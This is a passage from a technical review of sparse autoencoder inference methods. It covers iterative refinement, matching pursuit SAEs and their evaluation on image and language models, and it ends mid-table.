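People or language models write the descriptions of an SAE's latents from the encoder's activations, so a description may no longer fit if ITO makes its latent fire on different inputs. In the three-atom example, a tied encoder without a bias gives latent 1 an activation of 0.8 on $d_3$, so an accurate description of its firings would be "feature 1 or feature 3". OMP doesn't use latent 1 on $d_3$, so that description would be too broad. OMP also leaves latent 1 off on $d_1 + d_2$, even though feature 1 is present, so a description of "feature 1" would also mislead.

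Descriptions are usually based on a latent's strongest activations, and Smith's plot suggests that ITO mostly preserves these. Weaker activations are more of a problem. Someone who reads ITO's code for a single token sees perhaps 40 latents, all described from the encoder's activations, and the encoder would not have chosen some of them. Ignoring small coefficients wouldn't remove those latents, because gradient pursuit tends to give each latent it selects a substantial coefficient. It would be useful to write new descriptions from ITO's activations and compare how well the old and new ones predict those activations on fresh text.

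### Encoder, refinement or ISTA alone

*The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders* (Sun, Wang and Hu, 2026) makes a much broader comparison, covering four common defects of SAEs: feature absorption; feature splitting, where several latents divide one concept; dead latents, which almost never fire; and dense latents, which fire on a large share of tokens. Greater sparsity typically made several of these worse. Sun and colleagues blame amortized inference, because a shared encoder has to work for all inputs and may not produce the best code for any given input.

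To test this, they compared three ways of computing a code:

- Fully amortized inference uses the encoder's output.
- Semi-amortized inference starts from the encoder's output and refines it with a few ISTA steps.
- Non-amortized inference solves for the code from scratch with ISTA.

The models were Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. According to Papernotes' *The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, an online summary that appears to be machine-written, all three methods used the same decoder, and Sun and colleagues adjusted $\lambda$ to give the codes a similar density. These comparisons therefore keep the dictionary fixed, unlike the study's comparisons between SAEs trained at different sparsity levels.

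Sun and colleagues conclude that less amortization significantly reduced the defects. The table gives some of the figures from the summary. Normalized error is squared error relative to the size or variance of the activations. ΔF1 is how much a classifier's F1 rises when it uses the best two latents for a concept instead of the best one, and a large rise suggests splitting.

| SAE | Code | Normalized error | Dead latents | ΔF1 | Absorption rate |
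|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, TopK | Encoder | 1.499 | 30.7% | 0.053 | 22.5% |
| Pythia, TopK | Encoder, then ISTA | 0.087 | 2.2% | 0.036 | 13.4% |
| Gemma, JumpReLU | Encoder | 0.341 | 10.2% | 0.032 | 92.3% |
| Gemma, JumpReLU | Encoder, then ISTA | 0.236 | 8.6% | 0.001 | 0.0% |

Every number improves, but the Pythia baseline looks broken. Its normalized error of 1.499 is worse than the error of about 1 that would come from outputting the same constant vector for every activation. In Mendoza-Smith's tests, an ordinary SAE for the even smaller Pythia-70M had a squared relative error of about 0.12. Refinement may therefore have repaired a badly trained or badly scaled encoder, in which case the improvement is little evidence of what refinement would do for a good one.

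#### Absorption that a solver can and can't undo

The fall in absorption on Gemma from 92% to zero is also hard to explain, because a fixed dictionary limits how much absorption a solver can undo. Suppose $g$ is the direction for "starts with S", $s$ is a perpendicular direction for the rest of the meaning of "short", and the activation is $g + s$. If the atom for the "short" latent points along $g + s$, it can reconstruct the activation alone. Adding the "starts with S" latent would not reduce the error, so a sparse solver leaves it out and the absorption remains.

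If the atom points along $s + 0.3g$ instead, it accounts for only part of the general direction. OMP would then also activate the general latent, with a coefficient of 0.7, even if the encoder had learned to keep it off. Better inference can thus reduce absorption when the specific atom includes only part of the general direction. A drop to exactly zero would mean either that this holds in practically every case or that the result reflects some peculiarity of the measure or of this SAE. The summary describes the high starting value as an anomaly.

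For a BatchTopK SAE, running ISTA for 50 steps instead of 5 cut the normalized error from 0.477 to 0.046 but did not reduce absorption further. Absorption rose slightly, from 11.0% to 12.1%.

#### Dead latents and splitting

The other two measures are also ambiguous when the dictionary is fixed. An atom normally learns only from inputs on which its latent fires, so the atom of a latent that was dead for most of training may be close to random, unless the training method includes a way to revive dead latents. When ISTA starts to use that atom, the number of dead latents falls, but the latent has not gained a meaning. Conversely, a solver may stop using redundant atoms, which increases the number of dead latents but could be an improvement.

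A small ΔF1 can mean that one latent represents the concept well, or that neither of the best two does. For example, if one latent and two latents both give an F1 of 0.5, ΔF1 is zero even though the SAE has no good latent for the concept. Interpreting ΔF1 therefore requires the F1 scores themselves.

#### Less favourable results

Vafaii and colleagues, who propose their own iterative method, call the results of iterative inference on language models mixed. They describe several experiments by Sun and colleagues that the online summary omits. Refining BatchTopK codes with ISTA improved reconstruction but hardly changed probing scores. ISTA alone worsened splitting in a TopK SAE for Gemma and increased the number of dead latents in a standard SAE (with a ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty) for Pythia.

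The intervention results on Pythia-160M were better. Both semi-amortized and non-amortized inference improved selectivity in a targeted-probe test, which removes the latents for one concept and checks whether classifiers for other concepts still work. They also generally scored higher on interventions that change the text the model generates. These results matter more for practical use than counts of dead latents, but they come from one small model.

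Because the L1 problem is convex, any lasting difference between refinement and ISTA alone must come from stopping early or from using a different $\lambda$. The code after a few refinement steps is a compromise between the encoder's output and the L1 solution. If it is more interpretable than the full solution, solving the L1 problem more exactly does not always improve interpretability.

#### Is amortization the cause?

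The study also tracked the amortization gap during training, which is the difference in the L1 objective between the encoder's code and the optimal one. According to the Papernotes summary, the average gap shrank while the defects got worse. The summary presents this as evidence that a good average score doesn't guarantee interpretable features.

The finding also weakens the argument that amortization causes absorption and splitting. If the encoder's codes approach the optimum while these defects increase, the optimal codes may have them too. The objective would then contribute to them at least as much as the encoder does. This fits Dorrell's proof that a perfect solution of the nonnegative L1 problem must split general concepts. However, the gap is only a difference in objective values, and two codes with nearly the same value can use different latents. Scoring the optimal codes for absorption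 at each stage of training would help settle the question.

#### LocA-SAE

Solving for every code separately is slow, so Sun and colleagues also propose a faster alternative, the Local Amortized SAE (LocA-SAE). It sorts the latents of a trained SAE into groups by their angular variance,

$$\text{AVar}_j = 1 - \|\mu_j\|_2,$$

where $\mu_j$ is the average of the activations on which latent $j$ fires, after scaling each activation to length one. If they all point the same way, the angular variance is 0. If they are split evenly between two perpendicular directions, it is about 0.29. Each of eight groups gets its own encoder, initialized from the original one, and its own limit on the number of active latents. All the groups share a decoder, and further training adapts the SAE to these limits.

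LocA-SAE still computes each code in one pass, so it doesn't test iterative inference. Its separate encoders may matter less than its separate limits, because each latent in an ordinary linear encoder already has its own row of weights. High angular variance doesn't always mean that a latent mixes concepts, since a good latent for "starts with S" should fire on many unrelated words.

According to the summary, LocA-SAE had a normalized error of 0.427, no dead latents and an absorption rate of 5.5% on Pythia. It had less absorption than the refined TopK codes but a much higher error. On Gemma, it also had no dead latents, but Vafaii and colleagues note that it scored below the standard SAE on the probes.

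### What the model itself can read

Even a code that scores well on all these measures may not describe what the language model uses. Google DeepMind reports that Anthropic chose SAEs over stronger algorithms in its 2023 dictionary learning work partly because of this risk.

The risk arises because a neuron in a later layer takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries and applies a simple function to the result. It doesn't subtract one atom after another and recheck the residual. If detecting a feature takes dozens of such steps, later layers probably can't detect it, so it can't influence their output even if including it greatly improves the reconstruction.

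Smith considered ITO less likely to select features that no one-pass readout would detect, because its dictionary comes from an SAE, whose simple encoder had to be able to use each atom during training. On a particular input, though, ITO can still select such a feature, or omit one that the later layers respond to.

The three-atom example shows how this could happen. Suppose a later neuron reads the activation along $d_1$. When the activation is $d_3$, the neuron receives 0.8, as if feature 1 were present with a coefficient of 0.8. OMP correctly finds that only feature 3 produced the activation, while an encoder that projects onto the atoms also turns on latent 1. But the encoder's false positive makes its code a better guide than the OMP code to what this neuron will do.

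Even if a single readout cannot do explaining away, several transformer layers together might do some of it, since a later layer could suppress a signal that another feature already explains. Training may also arrange important features so that simple readouts work reasonably well. In that case, the encoder and ITO should usually agree on strongly active features, as they did for the latent in Smith's plot.

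An encoder with a hidden layer is a possible compromise, since it can compute more than a linear readout but no more than a network could plausibly compute itself. O'Neill and colleagues report that such encoders gave more interpretable features on language models.

ITO recovers more loss, which shows that its reconstructions preserve more of the information the model uses. This doesn't answer the objection, because the model receives only the sum of the atoms, and another set of atoms with the same sum would recover exactly as much loss. A better test would take latents that are active under ITO but not under the encoder, subtract their contributions from the original activation, and check whether the model's output changes as the latents' descriptions predict. The intervention results on Pythia come closest to this test so far, and they favour iterative inference.

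### Decomposing steering and task vectors

Researchers have also used ITO on vectors that are not ordinary activations. A steering vector is often the difference between the activations on two prompts, one with the desired property and one without. If their codes are $z_+$ and $z_-$, then approximately

$$v = x_+ - x_- \approx D(z_+ - z_-).$$

When $v$ is the activation on one prompt minus the activation on another, the decoder bias cancels out, and a feature that is stronger in the second prompt has a negative coefficient. An SAE's encoder is badly suited to such a vector because it subtracts a bias that is no longer there and its thresholds suit activations of normal size. Pursuit algorithms can work without the bias, and doubling $v$ doubles all their coefficients. But neither an SAE encoder nor nonnegative gradient pursuit can return a negative coefficient.

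Those negative coefficients can be important. At Google DeepMind, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda studied a steering vector that makes GPT-2 XL write about weddings, built from the prompt "I talk about weddings constantly" and its negation. They ran the encoder on each prompt separately, which kept its inputs similar to those it was trained on, and subtracted one code from the other. Using only the ten most active latents from the positive prompt gave a weak steering vector. Adding the three or five strongest latents that were active only on the negative prompt improved it drastically. Nonnegative gradient pursuit on the difference vector could not have represented these subtracted latents directly.

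Encoding the prompts separately isn't possible when a vector comes from somewhere else, such as an optimization procedure. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors*, a research post from 2024, therefore applied gradient pursuit to the vectors themselves. An earlier project by the same team had some success using ITO and its variants on simple in-context learning tasks, but weaker results on steering vectors. In these tasks, a model infers what to do from examples in its prompt, and a vector that carries such a task is called a task vector.

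The new experiments mainly used Phi-3 Mini, Microsoft's 3.8-billion-parameter model. The clearest success was a refusal-related direction, which gradient pursuit reconstructed from two atoms. The latents for both atoms fire on refusal-related text, and one fires especially on apologies. The reconstruction had a stronger effect on refusals than the original vector, without lowering the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

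When tuned to select two atoms, FISTA found the same two. So did a method that ran the encoder on individual prompts and compared the average codes of two prompt sets. This agreement makes it less likely that the atoms are an artifact of one algorithm, but it also means ITO was not needed to find them when suitable prompts were available. The evaluation used only 100 examples and one safety classifier, and the results were sensitive to the number of atoms. The reconstruction closest to the original vector was not the most effective, so distance is a poor guide to steering performance.

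The method was less successful with sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. The vector came from the difference between sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers to multiple-choice questions. Gradient pursuit with three atoms found three latents: one that fires on answers (some of them incorrect), one that may respond to repeated phrases, and one that fires after a multiple-choice answer. Together they steered the model less effectively than the original vector, although they didn't reduce the output to noise at high strength. On Gemma and Gemma 2, no sparse combination reproduced the effect at all.

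One of these latents tracked correct answers. On MMLU questions, it fired most strongly on the correct option 56.1% of the time, compared with 68.8% accuracy for Phi-3 Mini. But three other latents did equally well, and the result did not hold on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The decomposition may therefore have picked up the multiple-choice format and the correctness of the answers as much as sycophancy. A steering vector contains everything that differs between the two sets of examples, so an accurate decomposition will include the unwanted differences too.

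The post also reports results for vectors from MELBO, a method that searches for directions that strongly change a model's behaviour without specifying the change in advance. One vector made Phi-3 Mini begin its answers with an asterisk. Neither of the two atoms in the vector's reconstruction explained this behaviour. One had no interesting effect on the output until it broke the model at high strength, and the other turned instructions into arithmetic problems.

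## What changes when matching pursuit is the encoder during training?

ITO keeps the atoms an SAE has learned, including any that the encoder's errors distorted during training. A matching pursuit SAE (MP-SAE) computes its codes with matching pursuit while it learns the atoms, so it never uses a one-pass encoder. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) introduced the design in June 2025 and was later presented at the NeurIPS conference. A smaller companion paper, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025), applies it to MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.

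### How the encoder works

Unrolling an algorithm means writing out its steps as the layers of a network, so that gradient descent can train through them. In an MP-SAE, each layer is one step of matching pursuit, and all the layers share the dictionary $D$. The first layer starts from the activation minus the decoder bias. Since $D$ serves as both encoder and decoder, an MP-SAE has about half as many parameters as an ordinary SAE of the same width. But each step takes as much computation as a full pass through an ordinary encoder, as noted in the comments on the LessWrong post *training matching pursuit saes on llms*.

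If $j_t$ is the atom selected at step $t$, that step changes the residual to

$$r^{(t)} = \big(I - d_{j_t} d_{j_t}^\top\big)\, r^{(t-1)}.$$

The choice of atom has no useful derivative, because a tiny change in the dictionary normally leaves the same atom selected. Backpropagation therefore treats the choices for each input as fixed and passes gradients through the inner products and subtractions of the selected atoms. Atoms that weren't selected get no gradient from that input. The last selected atom moves towards the remaining residual, as decoder atoms do in an ordinary SAE. The gradient for an earlier atom has an extra term, because changing what it subtracts also changes the residual that all later steps receive.

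In the three-atom example, matching pursuit avoids the harmful TopK update on the activation $d_3$, because its code is correct and leaves no residual. On $d_1 + d_2$, however, it selects $d_3$ and then $d_2$, so $d_1$ gets no gradient even though its feature is present, and $d_3$ rotates towards $d_2$. Training with matching pursuit can therefore still damage a perfect dictionary.

### One atom at a time

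A TopK encoder selects all its latents from one set of pre-activations, whereas an MP-SAE recomputes the inner products after every selection. If it has just selected atom $i$ with inner product $g_i$, the inner product for any other atom $j$ becomes

$$d_j^\top r_{\text{new}} = d_j^\top r - (d_j^\top d_i)\, g_i.$$

Once matching pursuit has selected atom $i$, a near-duplicate of that atom has an inner product close to zero with the residual, so the algorithm selects a different atom. TopK would often select both copies and waste one of its $k$ places. Near-duplicates therefore harm a TopK SAE but do little harm in an MP-SAE's dictionary, as long as no input needs both.

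### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of steps. The number of active latents can be smaller than the number of steps, because the same atom can be selected more than once. Costa and colleagues used five steps for their vision-language models and ten for MNIST. On synthetic data, they instead stopped when the length of the residual fell below 0.05 or the set of active latents stopped changing. With this rule, simple inputs get fewer latents than complicated ones.

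The user can also change the number of steps after training, because each additional step lowers the squared error or leaves it unchanged. *From Flat to Hierarchical* tests this on activations from Meta's image model DINOv2. The MP-SAE's error kept falling as the number of active latents rose. TopK SAEs could get worse beyond their training $k$, apparently because their decoders had specialized in sums of exactly $k$ atoms. The error of ReLU SAEs levelled off once they had used every latent with a positive value.

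ITO on an ordinary SAE has the same flexibility. In both cases, the flexibility applies only to reconstruction error, and the extra latents may not mean anything.

The error doesn't always fall to the lowest value the dictionary allows, either. Both papers cite Mallat and Zhang's proof that it does, but that proof assumes the algorithm selects the inner product with the largest absolute value. The algorithm in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* selects the largest signed inner product, so it can stop reducing the error too early, as nonnegative matching pursuit did on $d_1 + d_2$. It would then keep selecting $d_2$ with a coefficient of zero forever. The second half of the stopping rule for synthetic data is there to end such loops.

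### Conditional orthogonality

The main motive for the MP-SAE was to learn dictionaries whose atoms can overlap, rather than to improve reconstruction. A single projection gives accurate coefficients only if the active atoms barely overlap, so Costa and colleagues argue that ordinary SAEs favour dictionaries in which nearly all atoms are close to perpendicular. Concepts in a hierarchy may not be arranged that way.

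The idea comes from Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. In their account, the vector for "bird" keeps the component for "animal" and adds a refinement perpendicular to it:

$$(v_{\text{bird}} - v_{\text{animal}})^\top v_{\text{animal}} = 0.$$

Costa and colleagues turn this into a condition on dictionaries. Give each atom $i$ a level $\ell(i)$ in the hierarchy. The dictionary is conditionally orthogonal if

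$$d_i^\top d_j = 0 \quad \text{whenever} \quad \ell(i) \neq \ell(j).$$

Atoms on the same level may overlap by any amount. The two conditions match only if the atom for "bird" represents the refinement alone, so that a bird activates both the "animal" and "bird" latents. The full vector for "bird" contains the vector for "animal", so the two are not perpendicular. The dictionary condition is also stricter, because it covers atoms on different branches, such as "animal" and the refinement for "oak".

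Subtracting each selected atom before choosing the next helps when child atoms overlap with each other but are perpendicular to their parent. Suppose a parent atom $p$ is perpendicular to two child atoms $c_1$ and $c_2$, which overlap by 0.6, and the activation is $0.5\,p + c_1$. The inner products with $p$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are 0.5, 1 and 0.6. A TopK encoder with $k = 2$ that projects onto the atoms selects the two children and misses the parent. Matching pursuit selects $c_1$ and subtracts it. The remainder, $0.5\,p$, has no overlap with $c_2$, so the second step selects the parent and the code is exact.

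#### Do real models have this geometry?

Later measurements support this only partly. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (Shang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) averaged the activations for each concept in pretrained models and compared parent and child concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings. Parent and child vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.72, and the difference between them was nearly perpendicular to the parent, as Park and colleagues had found. But the differences for two siblings had a similarity of about $-0.30$, so they point partly away from each other.

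Some of this is to be expected. If a parent's vector were the average of $n$ children's vectors, the children's differences from it would sum to zero, and if those differences were equally long, their average similarity would be $-1/(n-1)$, or $-0.33$ for four children. Whatever its cause, negative overlap between siblings prevents the one-pass encoder's mistake in the example above. With an overlap of $-0.3$, the inner product with $c_2$ is $-0.3$ instead of 0.6, and the TopK encoder gets the right answer. The case for matching pursuit is therefore strongest when siblings overlap positively.

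Two sources also question what the perpendicular refinements show. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a LessWrong post, objects that the orthogonality Park and colleagues report appears practically everywhere, even where it should not. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, accept that the geometry is real but attribute it more simply to the tendency of words that are close in WordNet to appear near each other in text. They prove that this tendency alone gives word vectors a hierarchical arrangement, with broad categories separating first and finer ones later. They find the arrangement both in word2vec, an older method that learns word vectors from word co-occurrence statistics, and in Gemma 2B. The geometry is therefore weak evidence that a language model has a special mechanism for hierarchies,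 but an SAE still has to deal with it.

### Recovering a synthetic tree

To test MP-SAEs on known features, Costa and colleagues adapted a synthetic hierarchy from earlier work on Matryoshka SAEs. It has 20 features in 20 dimensions: 11 top-level features, three of which have three children each. Every input contains exactly one top-level feature, and 36% of inputs also contain one of its children, so the average L0 is 1.36. Features on different levels are perpendicular, while the overlap between siblings ranges from 0 to 0.9. The other SAEs had a target L0 of 1.36, while the MP-SAE decided when to stop selecting features based on its residual.

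| Overlap between siblings | ReLU and BatchTopK | Matryoshka | MP-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Child atoms absorb part of the parent | Avoids absorption in some runs, but gives siblings a negative overlap | Recovers all atoms and coefficients |
| 0.3 | Absorption; captures some of the overlap | Inconsistent; misses the overlap | Recovers all atoms and coefficients |
| 0.6 | Captures the overlap partly, best among children | Misses the overlap | Keeps the levels apart; captures the overlap partly |
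| 0.9 | Captures some similarity among children | Poor | Keeps the levels apart, but uses only one child per parent |

The decline at high overlap must come from learning the atoms, because matching pursuit would make no mistakes here with the true dictionary. For an input $a\,p + b\,c$, the atom with the largest inner product is always $p$ or $c$, since a sibling's inner product is scaled down by its overlap. Subtracting that atom's component leaves an exact multiple of the other.

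The failure of the ordinary SAEs isn't due to weak inference either. With 20 linearly independent features in 20 dimensions, there is no superposition, and a single linear map can read off every coefficient. The trouble is that a child never occurs without its parent, so reconstruction cannot settle what the child's atom should be:

$$a\,p + b\,c = (a - \alpha b)\,p + b\,(c + \alpha p).$$

For any $\alpha$ between 0 and $a/b$, the mixed atom $c + \alpha p$ gives the same reconstruction with no more latents. The L1 penalty is also lower for the mixture. With $a = b = 1$ and $\alpha = 1$, a single unit-length atom along $c + p$ reconstructs the input with a coefficient of $\sqrt{2}$, while the correct code's coefficients add up to 2.

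Training with matching pursuit favors $\alpha = 0$ because matching pursuit never refits old coefficients. Two atoms that occur together can therefore give an exact code in two steps only if they are perpendicular. Any overlap leaves a residual, so training removes the overlap. If this explanation is right, the MP-SAE's success here depends on a weakness of matching pursuit. OMP would refit the coefficients of $p$ and $c + \alpha p$ exactly, so training with OMP would not favor separating them.

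Tied weights could produce the same pressure without iteration. A TopK encoder that projects onto its own atoms also gets the coefficients wrong when two active atoms overlap. Only the MP-SAE had tied weights in this experiment, so a tied TopK SAE would have been an important control. It might do as well as the MP-SAE when siblings don't overlap, and worse only when they do.

### Reconstruction on images

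On MNIST, Costa and colleagues compared the MP-SAE with ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, using the images as inputs instead of a network's activations. With 1,000 atoms, the MP-SAE reconstructed the digits better at every L0 they tried, despite having half the parameters. With L0 fixed at 10, its reconstruction kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the others levelled off.

The results were similar for the final layers of four image models: DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP and an ordinary vision transformer. At comparable L0, the MP-SAE explained more variance than the ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs on all four. CLIP and SigLIP are vision-language models that map images and captions into one shared space. The SAEs had 25 atoms per dimension and trained on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet for 50 epochs, or about 17 billion activations for DINOv2. Both papers show these comparisons in graphs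 without listing the values, and each setting on the large models had one training run.

Part of the gain would appear without training an MP-SAE, since running OMP on an ordinary SAE's dictionary also improves on that SAE's encoder. Running matching pursuit on the TopK dictionaries would show how much of the gain comes from the atoms the MP-SAE learns.

Costa and colleagues suggest that the MP-SAE may also find some of the features behind the nonlinear error that Engels and colleagues measured. Each step is linear in the residual, but the residual depends on earlier choices, so a later step can detect a feature that no fixed direction in the original activation would reveal. Higher variance explained is only indirect evidence for this, because it could equally come from a smaller linear error. Splitting the MP-SAE's error into linear and nonlinear parts would test this directly.

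### Overlapping atoms, separate selections

Matching pursuit guarantees that the residual after each step is perpendicular to the atom just selected, but not to the earlier ones. Consecutive atoms don't have to be perpendicular to each other either. For example, the two it selects on $d_1 + d_2$ overlap by 0.6. In practice, Costa and colleagues found that the residual was often nearly perpendicular to all the atoms selected so far.

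To measure overlap in whole dictionaries, they used the Babel function,

$$\mu_1(r) = \max_{|S| = r}\ \max_{j \notin S}\ \sum_{i \in S} |d_i^\top d_j|,$$

which is the largest total overlap between one atom and $r$ others. In the three-atom dictionary, $\mu_1(1) = 0.8$ and $\mu_1(2) = 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4$, both because of $d_3$.

On MNIST and on the four image models, the MP-SAE's dictionary had higher Babel scores than the other SAEs' dictionaries, but the atoms the MP-SAE selected for the same input had lower scores. Many pairs of atoms in its dictionary also overlap noticeably, whereas the overlaps in the ordinary SAEs cluster sharply around zero. This suggests that the dictionary's higher scores aren't due only to a few near-duplicates, which could raise them because the Babel function takes a maximum.

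One would expect this pattern if the MP-SAE lets siblings overlap but keeps atoms that occur together dissimilar. It doesn't show that the overlapping atoms are siblings in any hierarchy of concepts. The low overlap among selected atoms also comes partly from the selection rule, which lowers the score of any atom similar to one already in the code. More overlap in the dictionary makes it harder to guarantee that a sparse code is unique. Costa and colleagues cite a result that matching pursuit can still recover the right atoms if the strong overlaps stay within small groups, as they do in the synthetic tree. It is an open question whether they also do so in the learned dictionaries.

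#### From whole digits to pen strokes

The MNIST atoms are easier to judge because we can look at them. The MP-SAE's most frequently active atoms look like pen strokes, while those with the largest average coefficients look like complete, idealized digits. The MP-SAE tends to select the digits first and then correct them with strokes. For a zero with an extra stroke inside, two atoms captured the overall shape. The TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs built digits mostly from strokes, and the ReLU SAE mostly from whole digits.

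Costa and colleagues interpret this as a sign of hierarchy. Some of the ordering is automatic, since matching pursuit always takes the largest contribution first, but the dictionary's mix of digits and strokes is learned. Correcting a digit's outline also differs from narrowing a general concept to a specific one, so we can infer little from this result about whether an MP-SAE would separate "bird" from "animal".

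### Features shared by images and captions

Although vision-language models put images and captions in the same space, SAEs that train on both tend to learn separate latents for each. Costa and colleagues trained SAEs with an L0 of five on the roughly 100,000 images and 500,000 captions of the COCO dataset. They scored each latent by

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_i] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}[z_i]},$$

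after correcting for the larger number of captions. A latent that responds only to images scores 1, and one that responds only to text scores 0.

Most scores were near 0 or 1 with ordinary SAEs, but they were spread much more evenly with the MP-SAE, and many were near 0.5. This held for CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2. The proposed explanation is that the first steps remove what is specific to images or to text, which makes the residuals of an image and its caption more alike, so later steps can use the same atoms for both.

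A score of 0.5 shows only that a latent is equally active on the two kinds of input. A latent that fired on pictures of zebras and captions about trains would get the same score as one that fired on zebras in both. A more convincing test would check whether the latents that fire on an image also fire on its own caption more often than on other captions.

### One small language model

The only language model in these experiments is a four-layer transformer with about one million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Costa and colleagues trained ReLU, TopK and MP-SAEs on activations from the middle of the model, with four latents per dimension and an L0 of 100. They call the results preliminary.

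The reconstruction results agreed with those on images. The MP-SAE's error kept falling when it used more than 100 latents, while the TopK SAE's rose sharply. Early in training, the MP-SAE's error had levelled off rather than continuing to fall, so whether the extra steps help depends on the learned atoms. The Babel scores also matched the image results, with more overlap in the dictionary and less among the selected atoms.

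Another structural result carried over only partly. On image models, the MP-SAE used more varied combinations of latents as L0 increased, while the variety soon levelled off in ordinary SAEs. *From Flat to Hierarchical* presents this as a sign that the MP-SAE discovers modular structure. On TinyStories, the variety rose and then fell as L0 increased.

None of these tests examined what the language latents mean. The evidence that an MP-SAE avoids absorption comes from the synthetic tree, and the evidence for shared features comes from vision-language models. Costa and colleagues designed the MP-SAE for features that form hierarchies or that a linear readout can't detect. They expect it to suit other structures less well and don't present it as a better SAE in general.

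### Stored activations instead of trained atoms

Matching pursuit can also build a dictionary without gradient descent. In *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025) go through a language model's activations and try to reconstruct each one from those already in the dictionary. If the error is above a threshold, they add the activation as a new atom. This takes about 1% of the data and training time of an SAE, which allowed them to build dictionaries for the 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on a single consumer GPU. Each atom is labeled with the prompt and token that produced it, but these labels can mislead. For example, one atom from the token "a" responded to offers of help with homework. On Pythia models, ITDA generally reconstructed activations better than ReLU SAEs but worse than TopK SAEs, and on Gemma 2 2B it did substantially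 worse than SAEs.

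## Do dictionaries trained with iterative inference work better on language models?

Costa and colleagues tested the MP-SAE on only one very small language model. In December 2025, David Chanin, one of the creators of SynthSAEBench, compared it with standard SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. The MP-SAE reconstructed the activations best, but its latents did worse on the other tests. In October 2026, Vafaii and colleagues presented another iterative method, BeFOND, whose latents did better than those of ordinary SAEs on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. Training with iterative inference can therefore help or hurt, and the two methods differ in much more than how they compute a code.

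### Matching pursuit on Gemma 2 2B

Chanin trained SAEs with about 32,000 latents on 300 million tokens of activations from layer 12. Two MP-SAEs stopped adding atoms when the residual fell below a set length, or after 300 or 400 steps at most. Their average L0s were about 85 and 265. A third MP-SAE always took 85 steps. The comparison SAEs were BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with the same two L0 values, width and training data.

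At both L0 values, the MP-SAEs explained the most variance and the Matryoshka SAEs the least. The MP-SAE with a fixed number of steps did slightly better than the one that adapted the number to each input.

In sparse probing on more than 100 classification tasks, all the MP-SAEs did clearly worse than the ordinary SAEs, whether the classifier could use one latent or 16. Splitting a concept among a handful of latents therefore doesn't fully explain the MP-SAEs' worse results, since a classifier with 16 latents could combine them.

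On Gemma, the MP-SAE had much more absorption than the ordinary SAEs, and the Matryoshka SAEs had the least. This result was more surprising, because the MP-SAE had avoided absorption on Costa and colleagues' synthetic tree.

Chanin's explanation is that absorption itself improves reconstruction at a given L0, because using one latent to represent what would otherwise take two leaves room for another active latent. Training rewards absorption because the loss measures only reconstruction, and a more powerful encoder may be better at exploiting this shortcut.

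On the synthetic tree, the MP-SAE kept adding atoms until the residual was almost zero, so it gained little from covering a parent and a child with one atom. On Gemma, it stops after a fixed 85 steps, long before the residual approaches zero. Covering both with one atom then frees a step that can lower the final error. This difference may explain why the result on the tree did not carry over.

The lengths of the atoms also changed unexpectedly. Chanin's implementation starts with atoms of length one but, like the original MP-SAE code, lets training change their lengths. In the MP-SAEs with the lower L0, they fell below one. If an atom has length $a < 1$, one step of matching pursuit removes only a fraction $a^2$ of the residual's component along that atom, so these MP-SAEs subtract less than the full amount. That could be useful, because overlap with other active features often makes the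 first coefficients too large, as with the 1.4 that matching pursuit gives $d_3$ in the three-atom example. It could also be another shortcut, and Chanin did not determine which explanation is right.

Chanin stresses that these are impressions from a few SAEs, with one SAE per setting and no inspection of what the latents represent. Chanin also says the absorption test might not be valid for MP-SAEs, but could not think of a reason why. One possible reason is the order in which matching pursuit selects atoms. Selecting an atom lowers the residual's inner product with every atom that overlaps positively with it, so a general latent can stay inactive merely because another atom was selected first. The latent still misses examples of its concept, so the result is the same for someone who relies on it.

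### The same pattern with known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used SynthSAEBench to check whether the atoms match the model's features, which can't be checked on Gemma. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five training runs for each. The pattern was the same as on Gemma. The MP-SAEs explained the most variance but had poor MCC and F1, while the Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed poorly but had the best MCC and F1. The ranking held when they varied the correlations between features, how often features fire, how much their strength varies and how deep the hierarchy goes.

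They then reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256 in stages while keeping all 16,384 features, which forces the features to overlap more. This lowered the variance explained by every other type of SAE, as one would expect, but raised it for the MP-SAE, even though the MP-SAE's MCC and F1 fell. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the MP-SAE exploits "superposition noise", the accidental overlap between unrelated features.

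A rough calculation shows how this could work. Suppose matching pursuit has already found every active feature that has a latent, and the residual points in a random direction. The algorithm still selects the atom that fits best. If the 4,096 atoms are also random, the best one removes about 5% of the remaining squared error in 256 dimensions, but less than 1% in 1,536. Unrelated atoms therefore improve reconstruction more when there are fewer dimensions, and each one selected adds a false latent to the code. A one-pass encoder has less opportunity to add these false latents because it does not use the residual.

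The problem may be smaller in a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the features in their standard 768-dimensional benchmark overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. If Gemma represents far fewer features than that, there is less accidental overlap to exploit.

Later runs by Vafaii and colleagues give a better picture of the MP-SAE's atoms. They used a slightly simplified version of the benchmark and a higher target L0, again with 4,096 latents. The table shows the average MCC between learned and true atoms.

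| SAE | 768 dimensions | 256 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.49 |
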